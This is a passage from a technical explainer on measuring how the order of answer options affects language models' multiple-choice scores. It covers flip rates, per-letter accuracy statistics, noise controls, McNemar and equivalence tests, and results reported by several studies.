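The formula is exact only for balanced orders. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders, the pooled score typically differed from the product by about a sixth, and by about two thirds in the worst case. An evaluator can correct for this by counting how often each stable question's chosen option appeared at each position and subtracting any imbalance from the shares. A missing answer also upsets the balance, so the researchers included only the questions that a model had answered in every order.

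### How accuracy limits the flip rate

A question flips only if the model chooses at least two different options, and at most one of them is correct. Every flipping question therefore produces at least one wrong answer. With *N* questions and *K* rotations, a model whose accuracy over all rotations is *A* gives *NK*(1 − *A*) wrong answers, so no more than that many questions can flip. Dividing by *N* gives the limit:

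*F* ≤ *K*(1 − *A*)

With four options, a model that is 95% accurate can flip on at most 20% of the questions, and one that is 98% accurate can flip on at most 8%. At 75% accuracy or below, the formula sets no limit. The accuracy has to be averaged over the rotations, because a model that always picks A scores 100% when every correct answer is at A but still flips on every question.

An exam that is too easy is therefore a weak test for order effects. *Bits or permutations?* describes a study in which Tamba ran four commercial models through every order and found statistically detectable position bias only where a model's baseline accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Across the models and exams of Ok and colleagues, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The formula does not fully explain this, because the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option exams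 where accuracy was 75% or lower.

The accuracies under any two rotations differ by at most the flip rate *F*, which is 30 points for Model X and 10 for Model Y. If a question does not flip, the model gets it either right under every rotation or wrong under every rotation, so only questions that flip can change the accuracy.

Two models therefore cannot trade places between rotations if their scores differ by more than the sum of their flip rates. Models with closer scores often do. On exams with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that 15.4% of model pairs traded places across the rotations.

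### Accuracy at each letter

The placement range and RStd measure how much accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer. Let *A*ⱼ be the model's accuracy when every correct answer is at letter *j*. The placement range is the highest *A*ⱼ minus the lowest, and RStd is the standard deviation of the *A*ⱼ values. RStd is short for "standard deviation of recalls". A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer is at that letter.

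Zheng and colleagues moved all the correct answers in MMLU to one letter at a time, using models from 2023:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Placement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 27.0 |

Llama-30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5-turbo in the original order and 3 points above it when every correct answer is at A. The standard deviation of the four accuracies is 4.8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 9.7 for Llama-30B. The placement range uses only the best and worst letters, so it measures how far a badly arranged answer key could move the score. RStd takes all the letters into account. Li and colleagues use the placement range to compare newer models. It is usually smaller for these models, but DeepSeek-V4's was still 8.1 points when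 it answered MMLU questions directly, without sample questions.

An evaluator who has already run the rotations can calculate both statistics without running the model again, because each question has exactly one rotation that puts its correct answer at A, one that puts it at B, and so on. The accuracy at each letter then splits into two parts:

*A*ⱼ = *S* + *F h*ⱼ

*S* is the share of questions the model gets right under every rotation, and *h*ⱼ is its accuracy on the flipping questions when their correct answers are at letter *j*. *S* is the same for every letter, so RStd equals *F* × SD(*h*). The placement range equals *F* times the gap between the highest and lowest *h*ⱼ, and neither score can exceed the flip rate, *F*.

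Zheng and colleagues originally calculated RStd from a single order, assuming that the correct answers were randomly placed. With a single order, RStd compares different questions at each letter, and the questions at one letter may be harder. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) showed GPT-4.1 mini one option at a time and asked it to score each, so position could not affect the answers. On 1,140 MMLU questions, its accuracy was still 77.4% where the original answer was D, compared with 83.5–86.6% for the other letters, and RStd was 3.2 points. Many of the D questions had "all of the above" or something similar as their correct answer, which a model cannot judge without seeing the other options. Without those questions, accuracy at D rose to 82.6%. Rotation removes this problem by using the same questions at every letter.

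RStd can also fall while the order changes about as many answers as before. Hanna and Feng had Llama-3.1-8B answer the MMLU questions directly, and then again with an instruction to reason first. With that instruction, the model's accuracy became almost the same at every letter, so RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but the flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%.

The positional skew and RStd usually agree. Across the results of Ok and colleagues, the skew and SD(*h*) had a rank correlation of 0.92. But neither measure can replace the other. Suppose a model chooses between two wrong options on every question, picking whichever is at A or C. Its flip rate is 100% and its skew is 0.25, but its accuracy is zero at every letter, so RStd and the placement range are also zero. If one of the two options were correct, the model would be right whenever the correct answer was at A or C and wrong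 otherwise, and the placement range would be 100 points.

| Statistic | The question it answers | Needs the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | On how many questions does the order change the model's choice? | No |
| Positional skew | On those questions, how strongly do the answers favor certain positions? | No |
| Pooled standard deviation | How unevenly do all the answers fall on the letters? | No |
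| Placement range | How many points separate the best and worst letters for the correct answer? | Yes |
| RStd | How much does accuracy typically vary from letter to letter? | Yes |

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

A model with an average accuracy of 50% over all orders might get the same half of the questions right in every order, or it might get every question right in half of the orders. Goliakova and colleagues separate these cases with worst accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right in every order tested. It is 50% in the first case and zero in the second. Best accuracy is the share that a model gets right in at least one order. The difference between the two is the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders but not in others. This share can be smaller than the flip rate, because the flip rate also counts switches between two wrong options.

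Average accuracy is the better guide when the order varies unpredictably in use. Worst accuracy is more useful when someone could choose the order to mislead the model, or when the evaluator wants to count only knowledge that doesn't depend on the order.

*MMBench* (2023), a test for vision-language models, uses worst accuracy over the rotations under the name CircularEval. It saves time by skipping a question's remaining rotations after the first wrong answer. The evaluator then can't calculate the flip rate, because a model that got the first rotation wrong might have given the same wrong answer on the rest or changed its answer.

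Worst accuracy falls as the number of orders grows, so results from different designs are not comparable. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU. It got 64.8% of the questions right in the original order, 58.2% in all four rotations, and 40.4% in all 24 orders. Even rare errors add up, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right in each order would be right in all four rotations on 89% of questions and in all 24 orders on 48%.

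Zong and colleagues also report that many models fell below chance, which they set at 25% for four options. That benchmark is right for a model that picks an answer at random and keeps it however the options are ordered. A model that guesses afresh in each order would answer correctly in all four rotations on only 0.4% of questions, and almost never in all 24 orders. A worst accuracy below 25% therefore does not mean that a model knows less than one that guesses at random.

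The number of options matters for the same reason. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of how well models understand comics, has questions with up to seven options, and requiring seven correct answers in a row is strict. For questions with more than four options, it also reports whether the model's most common answer is correct. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) takes the most common answer over all 24 orders and calls the result "consistent accuracy", but for judges it uses the same name for a stricter score that requires the right verdict in both orders.

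If an evaluator counts every rotation as a separate question, a question with ten options has five times the weight of a question with two, which can make the average misleading. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that this weighting sometimes raised the average above the score in the original order, because the questions with more options were easier. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging over each question's rotations first, then over the questions. The study also found that models ranked much the same by original-order score as by worst accuracy over the rotations, and concluded that one order is enough for a fair comparison. That conclusion is safest when the models' scores are far apart.

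## Telling a real asymmetry from noise, and showing that there is none

A model can give different answers to the same question asked twice. If an evaluator asks each question once in the original order and once in a new one, some of the answers that change would have changed without the reordering. To learn how many, the evaluator has to ask each question more than once in the same order.

### Repeating the same order

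Many models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable token, but its answers can still vary because servers process requests in batches, and rounding differs slightly depending on which requests share a batch. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small model at temperature zero on 3,380 questions, then restarted it and ran them again. Between the two runs, 24.56% of the texts differed and 1.38% of the answers changed between right and wrong. In one math problem, a server setting that should not affect the output led the model to insert a word partway through its solution, and it went on to answer 13 instead of 26.

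Sometimes this noise is negligible. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of options. Rerunning the questions in a different sequence changed 0.52% of choices overall, and up to 4.2% for the noisiest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Swapping two options changed between 38% and 73% of that model's choices, depending on the topic.

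In other cases noise accounts for most of the flips. Ok and colleagues gave three commercial models MMLU questions in four rotations, and asked the original order a second time:

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Two calls, same order, disagree | Two calls, different orders, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

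Reordering changed GPT-6 Luna's answers to a third of the questions, only somewhat more often than repeating the call unchanged did. Without the repeated call, all of those changes would have seemed to come from the order. For the other two models, Ok and colleagues could not distinguish the two rates.

### Subtracting the changes that happen by chance

The two rates must be based on the same number of calls, because four calls have more chances to disagree than two. Subtracting Luna's two-call rate of 16.8% from its four-call rate of 34.2% would give 17.4 points and greatly overstate the effect. When both rates use two calls, the difference is 21.0 − 16.8 = 4.2 points. Rane calls this kind of difference the excess flip rate. To correct the flip rate over four rotations, an evaluator also has to ask each question four times in the original order and count the questions on which those answers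 differ.

The excess is smaller than the underlying change in the model's behavior. Suppose a question has two options, and the model picks the first with probability *p* in the original order and *q* in the new one. Two calls in different orders disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two calls in the same order disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), depending on which order it is. Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression gives:

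excess = (*p* − *q*)²

If the new order raises the model's chance of picking an option from 50% to 70%, the excess is only 4 points.

The formula also requires repeats of both orders. Suppose a model picks at random between two options in the original order but always picks the same option in the new one. Two calls in different orders then disagree half the time, but so do two calls in the original order. An evaluator who repeats only the original order therefore finds no excess, while one who repeats both finds an excess of 25 points. Ok and colleagues repeated only the original order, so we can't tell from their figures how much order affects these three models.

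A single repeat can also be misleading. Rane ran the same setup three times, and the number of questions that changed between right and wrong ranged from 25 to 62 depending on which two runs were compared. When Rane treated one of these runs as a new setup and judged it against the other two, which happened to be the most alike, that run failed the test even though nothing had changed. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs. Mixing the repeats in with the reordered questions also helps, because sending the same requests in a different sequence raised the rate of chance changes from 1.38% to 1.72%.

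Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can remove this source of noise. Rane used software that does the arithmetic for each request in the same way whatever else is in the batch. Every repeated text was then identical, but runs were about 4% slower.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures a judge's repetition stability, the share of repeated calls that return the most common verdict. A high score can be falsely reassuring, because a judge that chooses between two verdicts by coin toss averages 75% over three calls. The disagreement rate between two calls, 50% for the same judge, is easier to interpret and can be subtracted directly.

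### McNemar's test for a net effect

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two orders. It gets 60 right only in the original order and 30 right only in the new one, so its accuracy falls by 3 points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the fall. It uses only these 90 questions, because the other 910, which the model got right both times or wrong both times, don't affect the difference. If the order has no effect on accuracy, each of the 90 is equally likely to be one the model got right in the original order or in the new one, like a coin toss. The probability that 90 coin tosses split 60–30 or more unevenly is about 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

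If the split is 45–45, accuracy does not change and the test finds no net effect, even though 90 answers changed between right and wrong. The evaluator needs the excess flip rate to tell whether the new order caused any of those changes. Rane found such a case when testing a setting that stores some of a model's intermediate results less precisely. Compared with one reference run, the setting turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong (*p* = 0.93). But answers changed about twice as often as when Rane changed only the sequence of requests, so the setting was affecting them.

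McNemar's test can also miss a strong position bias, because it compares accuracies, and a preference for A doesn't show up in accuracy when the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. An evaluator can detect the preference by comparing a run in which every correct answer is at A with one in which every correct answer is at another letter.

### Resampling whole questions

Running 400 questions in four orders produces 1,600 answers that are not independent, because a model that knows a fact will usually get that question right in all four orders. If the evaluator treats the answers as independent, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% margin of error of ±2.5 points. But if the model got each question either right in all four orders or wrong in all four, the correct margin would be ±4.9 points, the same as for 400 answers. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which put the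 correct answers to 400 legal questions at each of four positions, therefore calculates its intervals from 400 questions.

A clustered bootstrap handles this without a formula. The evaluator draws questions at random from the exam, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, keeping all of each question's answers together. The evaluator then recalculates the score, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. If questions share a reading passage or a topic, the evaluator may need to draw whole passages or topics instead.

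Keeping the answers together often narrows the interval when an evaluator compares two positions using the same questions, because differences in difficulty cancel out. *Maya a1* uses this to test whether accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer. It subtracts each question's average accuracy from its individual results, averages what is left at each position, and then shuffles the position labels within each question 2,000 times to see how much variation chance produces. Across 24 random orders of 270 questions with 12 options, the model Maya-v1 flipped on 10.7% of questions, but its accuracy varied by only 1.4 points between positions, well within the range expected by chance (*p* = 0.573). The model Laya flipped on 35.2% of questions, and its accuracy varied by 10.1 points, far more than chance would produce.

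### Showing that an effect is negligible

A test may find no significant difference only because it used too few questions. To show that an effect is negligible, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero.

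Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, applied this to the Law School Admission Test, an American exam with five options per question. Ku gave eight reasoning models the questions in their original order and with the options shuffled, and set a margin of 2 points. McNemar's test found no significant change in accuracy for any model, either on a recent exam of 77 questions or on ten older exams with 1,037 questions in total. Ku ran the equivalence tests only on the larger set, three for each model:

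| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 2 of 3 |
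| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 0 of 3 |

The 77-question exam was too small to show equivalence within 2 points. Shuffling raised the Llama-based model's accuracy on it from 53.2% to 64.9%, and even this 12-point rise was not significant (*p* = 0.078). On the larger set, the same model's accuracy barely changed, but it still failed every equivalence test. Because 259 answers changed between right and wrong, the 90% interval extends about 2.6 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within the 2-point margin.

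Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance because they were about equally common in both directions. This argument is weak on its own, since a position bias could produce the same pattern on an exam whose correct answers are spread evenly across positions. Another of Ku's experiments gives better support: the 7B model answered each question five times in the original order, and it gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of the questions.

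An evaluator can also set a margin for the excess flip rate. Under Rane's rule, a change passes if the upper confidence limit of the excess is at most 0.5 points and fails if the lower limit is above 0.5. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Equivalence testing also guards against the opposite mistake, treating a tiny effect as important because it is statistically significant. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put five options in a random order each time it asked a question. In one set of scenarios, Claude chose the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, while an unbiased model would choose it 20% of the time. The excess is only about 2 percentage points, even though the *p*-value for Claude's whole pattern of choices is below 10⁻¹⁸.

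### When a test is too easy to reveal a bias

The three models that passed all of Ku's equivalence tests each got only 12 to 22 of the 1,037 questions wrong in the original order. Their accuracy on these exams is evidently stable, but we can learn little from so few errors about which positions they would favor on questions that are hard for them.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) uses inspect_permute, a free tool that asks each question in every possible order and tests whether position affects the results. Tamba ran GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, making 24,000 calls at temperature zero. The detectable range mentioned earlier, roughly 60% to 95% accuracy, comes from these runs. Every leading model scores above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that finding no evidence of bias there means "not measurable,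 not unbiased".

The 95% limit depends on the size of the exam. If each question was asked once in every order, 24,000 calls cover 50 questions per subject for each model, and a larger exam could detect bias at higher accuracy. The lower limit of 60% is harder to accept as a general rule, because weak models show some of the largest recorded position effects, such as Qwen3-1.7B's drop of 56.9 points on MMLU. Tamba suggests that below this limit, a general difficulty in processing the questions hides the differences between subjects.

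### Choosing harder questions, and enough of them

The best questions for detecting order effects are those where the model's top two options have similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between these probabilities in the original order. They found that when reordering changed the model's answer to one question but not another, the question with the changed answer had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Rane found that random answer changes are also more common on uncertain questions, so the repeat-order control matters more on a harder exam.

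If the model's probabilities are not available, the evaluator can choose questions that other models often get wrong. Choosing questions that the tested model missed in the original order would bias the comparison, because its accuracy on them starts at zero and can only rise. Either way, a flip rate measured on questions chosen for difficulty does not apply to the exam as a whole.

The number of questions needed depends on *d*, the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and *δ*, the net difference in accuracy that the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level with McNemar's test, the approximate number is:

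*n* = 7.85 × *d*/*δ*²

To show equivalence within a margin *m* when the true difference is zero, the evaluator replaces 7.85 with 8.56 and *δ* with *m*. They can estimate *d* from a small pilot run.

| Answers that change between right and wrong | Questions to detect a 1-point difference | Questions to detect a 2-point difference | Questions to show equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
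| 3% | 2,400 | 590 | 640 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 6,400 |

By this formula, Ku would have needed about 5,300 questions to show equivalence for the Llama-based model and 6,400 for the 7B model. Harder questions increase *d*, which on its own would require a larger exam, but they help when they also increase the net effect. If both double, the evaluator needs half as many questions.

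If no answers change, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives an approximate upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the true rate of change. No changes in 100 questions is still compatible with a rate of 3%, while no changes in Rane's 3,380 questions puts the limit at 0.09%.

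## Testing multiple-choice exams for the effect of option order

An uneven spread of answers is often the first sign of an order effect. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from research papers. The system got 84% of 50 multiple-choice questions right, but chose D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B 8 times each.

The count of 22 Ds overstates the problem, because the system made only eight mistakes, so at least 14 of those Ds were correct. D was also always the last option, so the count can't show whether the system favored the letter or the last position. The developers asked each question in two more orders and took the most common answer, which corrected two mistakes on a separate set of questions. But they moved only the texts of the options, so D was still last in every order. That can weaken an order effect without revealing its source. To find the source, an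 evaluator has to first move the correct answers to different positions, then move the letters.

### Moving the correct answers

A fixed-answer test measures accuracy with every correct answer at A, then at B, and so on, using the same questions each time. Before starting, the evaluator removes or rewrites questions whose options refer to each other. A rotation set, which presents each question with its options in every rotated order, already includes all these runs.

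Sample questions in the prompt can themselves bias a model toward an option letter. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B tended to avoid C when the prompt had no sample questions and to favor it when the prompt had five. It is therefore best to run the test first without samples, and then with the samples that the real exam will use.

The favored letter also differs from model to model. In the same study, Llama-30B did best with the correct answers at A, but the instruction-trained version of Falcon-40B did best with them at D, scoring 69.1% at D and 38.3% at A. Even models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, had no common pattern, so an evaluator can't assume that a new model will favor the same letter as its predecessor.

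### Separating the letter from the place

In a fixed-answer test, the correct answer's letter and place change together. To separate them, the evaluator also has to list the letters out of order. The table shows this for a question with two options, where mercury is correct, and for two models that ignore the question:

| Options as listed | Correct letter | Correct place | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks the first option |
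|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) mercury, B) iron | A | First | Right | Right |
| A) iron, B) mercury | B | Second | Wrong | Wrong |
| B) mercury, A) iron | B | First | Wrong | Right |
| B) iron, A) mercury | A | Second | Right | Wrong |

The top two rows show the normal exam, on which the two models get identical results. Their results differ only when B comes before A. With four options, the correct answer can have any of four letters in any of four places, which makes 16 combinations. Rotating the letters and the options independently produces all of them. Averaging the results over the places gives the accuracy for each letter, and averaging over the letters gives the accuracy for each place.

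Zheng and colleagues used a cheaper approach. They changed or removed the labels and checked whether accuracy still varied from letter to letter, as measured by RStd. These are their results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU:

| Labels | RStd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| A, B, C, D in shuffled order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

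If GPT-3.5-turbo favored a position, shuffling the letters would spread that advantage over all four letters and bring RStd close to zero, but RStd barely fell. When the letters were removed, only a preference for a position could remain, and RStd dropped to 1.0. Both results indicate that the model mainly favored certain letters.

This does not hold for every model. With the labels removed, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still clearly favored certain positions, and the unevenness of Llama-2-70B on MMLU rose slightly, possibly because its letter and position preferences had partly canceled each other out. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite another mixed case from the same experiments, in which Falcon-7B-Instruct's RStd fell from 28.7 to 13.7 without labels, so about half of the unevenness remained. They list letter versus position among the disputed choices in test design.

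Both ways of changing the labels also alter the task. A list labeled C, A, D, B is unusual, and the drop in accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9% suggests that it confused GPT-3.5-turbo. Without labels, the model has to write out its chosen option in full or, if its probabilities are available, the evaluator compares the length-adjusted probabilities of the option texts. A change in RStd could come partly from this new way of answering.

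Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, shuffled the letters again on 11 models and judged the test inconclusive because the change in RStd varied widely across models. They then replaced the letters with symbols that have no natural order. Accuracy on MMLU fell for every model, and most models became more uneven than they had been with A to D, evidently because they favoured some of the new symbols over others.

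Even switching between familiar labels can change the measured bias. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used questions with more than one correct answer. Averaged across three models, RStd, its measure of bias, was 7.4 with the standard labels, 10.2 with numbers and 11.6 with lowercase letters. An evaluator who changes the labels once and sees less bias may only have found labels that this model treats more evenly.

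An evaluator who only wants a fair score doesn't need to separate a preference for letters from a preference for positions, because a rotation set gives every option each letter and each position equally often. Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, also treats the two preferences as one. The distinction matters more when the model will be used without letters, for example to choose from an unlabeled list, because only the position preference would remain.

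### Scores and rankings in early studies

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how far reordering could move a score if someone who knew the answers chose the order. For each question, they looked for an order in which the model was right and one in which it was wrong:

| Exam | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
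|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

The gaps range from 13 to 74 points. They are much larger than a placement range would be, because the best order can differ from question to question, whereas a fixed-answer test puts every correct answer at the same letter. Chance also adds to the gaps. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in some orders and wrong in others on almost every question, so its gap would be nearly 100 points even if it favored no position.

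The researchers argue that a model changes its answer when it is uncertain between two or three options and their positions affect which one it picks. They asked each model to rank the options, then removed all but its top two, keeping them in their original order. On the common-sense exam, GPT-4's top two included the correct answer 95.1% of the time, but its accuracy stayed at about 84%, so the difficulty lay in choosing between the strong options. The positions of those two options also mattered. Putting GPT-4's preferred option first and its runner-up last, or the reverse, reproduced 63% of the original gap on that exam. When the researchers fixed the two in adjacent places and moved only the others, 23% of the gap remained.

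As weaker evidence, they report that when asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions that flipped. That figure would support the argument only if the models answered yes much less often for questions that did not flip.

Alzahrani and colleagues studied how small changes to MMLU affect leaderboards, which rank models by their scores. The changes included reordering the options, replacing the label symbols and scoring answers differently, and they could shift a model by as many as eight places in a ranking of 11.

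The test of shuffling alone used three subjects, whose questions were checked by hand to confirm that no option depended on its position. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6b fell from third to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%, while Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth.

Those large changes in rank reflect small differences in score. The three subjects have about 300 questions in total, which gives each score a margin of error of about 5.5 points. After the shuffle, the models in fourth to ninth place were all within 4.6 points of each other. Most of the models scored below 41% on questions where guessing gives 25%, so they were probably unsure of many answers. The top two models kept their places. The experiment is good evidence that testing with a single option order can't reliably rank weak models with similar scores, but it doesn't show that reordering would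 change the ranking of strong models with clear gaps between their scores.

### Fixed-answer results in 2026

Li and colleagues ran fixed-answer tests on all 14,042 MMLU questions with eight models, none of them in a thinking mode. They compared four prompts. In two of them, the model had to answer directly, and in the other two it reasoned step by step first. The table gives the placement range in points:

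| Model | Direct | Direct, with five samples | Step by step | Step by step, with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

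Adding "Let's think step by step" to the direct prompt reduced the range for six of the eight models, and the average range fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. GPT-5.2's range did not change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose. Adding samples had less consistent effects. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's range from 1.6 to 10.1 points when the model answered directly, and GPT-5.2 had its largest range when it received samples with worked reasoning.

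Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model has the largest average range, but size doesn't reliably predict the range among the others. When both models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the range of Qwen3-8B. A developer who switches to a larger model, or only changes the prompt, should repeat the test.

The researchers also tested translations of MMLU, using the step-by-step prompt without samples:

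| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
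| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's range was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B was fairly even in four languages but had a range of 29.5 points in Arabic. For each language other than English, Li and colleagues used 25 questions per subject, or 1,425 in total. Chance could produce a range of two or three points in a sample that size, so the small differences in the table mean little, but it could not plausibly produce 20.8 or 29.5. A good result in English therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to test in one fixed order in another language.

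Accuracy was usually highest when the correct answer was option A. The letters always appeared in alphabetical order, so these tests can't show whether the models favored the letter A or the first position.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues tested this mode in DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 and concluded that thinking models have almost no position bias. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026), however, reports that bias rises as the reasoning gets longer.

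The first conclusion rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy became more even across the answer letters with thinking. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already so even without thinking that there was little room for improvement, and thinking lowered its accuracy. Similar accuracy at every letter doesn't rule out an order effect. In Hanna and Feng's test of Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning made accuracy almost equal at every letter, but the flip rate stayed above 53%.

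Both findings can be true if difficult questions lead to longer reasoning and also flip more often. Suppose an exam has 900 easy questions, on which a model reasons briefly, and 100 hard ones, on which it reasons at length:

| Questions | Flip rate without thinking | Flip rate with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 5% | 1% |
| 100 hard | 50% | 30% |
| All 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.9% |

The flip rate is lower with thinking than without it on both kinds of question. But within the thinking mode, questions with long reasoning flip 30 times as often as those with short reasoning, so comparing questions by reasoning length would show bias rising with more thinking.

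There is good evidence that hard questions lead to longer reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning. On the questions where the two differed most, the reasoning was at least 21% longer. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied a different bias, the influence of a model's values on its numerical estimates, gives an example of how reasoning length can mislead. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine questions. But models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavored, so the first estimate could explain both the length and the bias. The researchers therefore warn against reading the pattern as proof that longer reasoning prevents bias.

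Accuracy explains much of the difference between models. The six large reasoning models Ku tested switched between right and wrong answers on only 0.5–6.2% of the law school questions when the options were shuffled. The two small ones switched on 25–30%, although they had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and wrote their reasoning in the same format. Writing out a chain of reasoning was therefore not enough to make the answers stable.

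Many of the small models' changes were probably due to chance. When Ku asked the 7B model each question five times with the options in the same order, its answers were not all the same on 64.7% of the questions. Even if only one of the five answers differed each time, 4 of the 10 pairs of answers would disagree, so two calls must have disagreed on at least 26% of questions on average. Shuffling the options changed 29.7% of the model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The first figure counts any change of answer and the second counts only changes in correctness, but chance could account for most of the changes.

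The results for the large models are also limited by the ceiling effect that Tamba describes. Ku turned off thinking for two of these models, but only with the options in their original order. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% for GPT-5 and from 97.9% to 95.4% for Claude Opus 4. Thinking made these models more accurate, which leaves fewer answers that could flip when the options are reordered, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also made the models less sensitive to order on the questions that were still hard for them.

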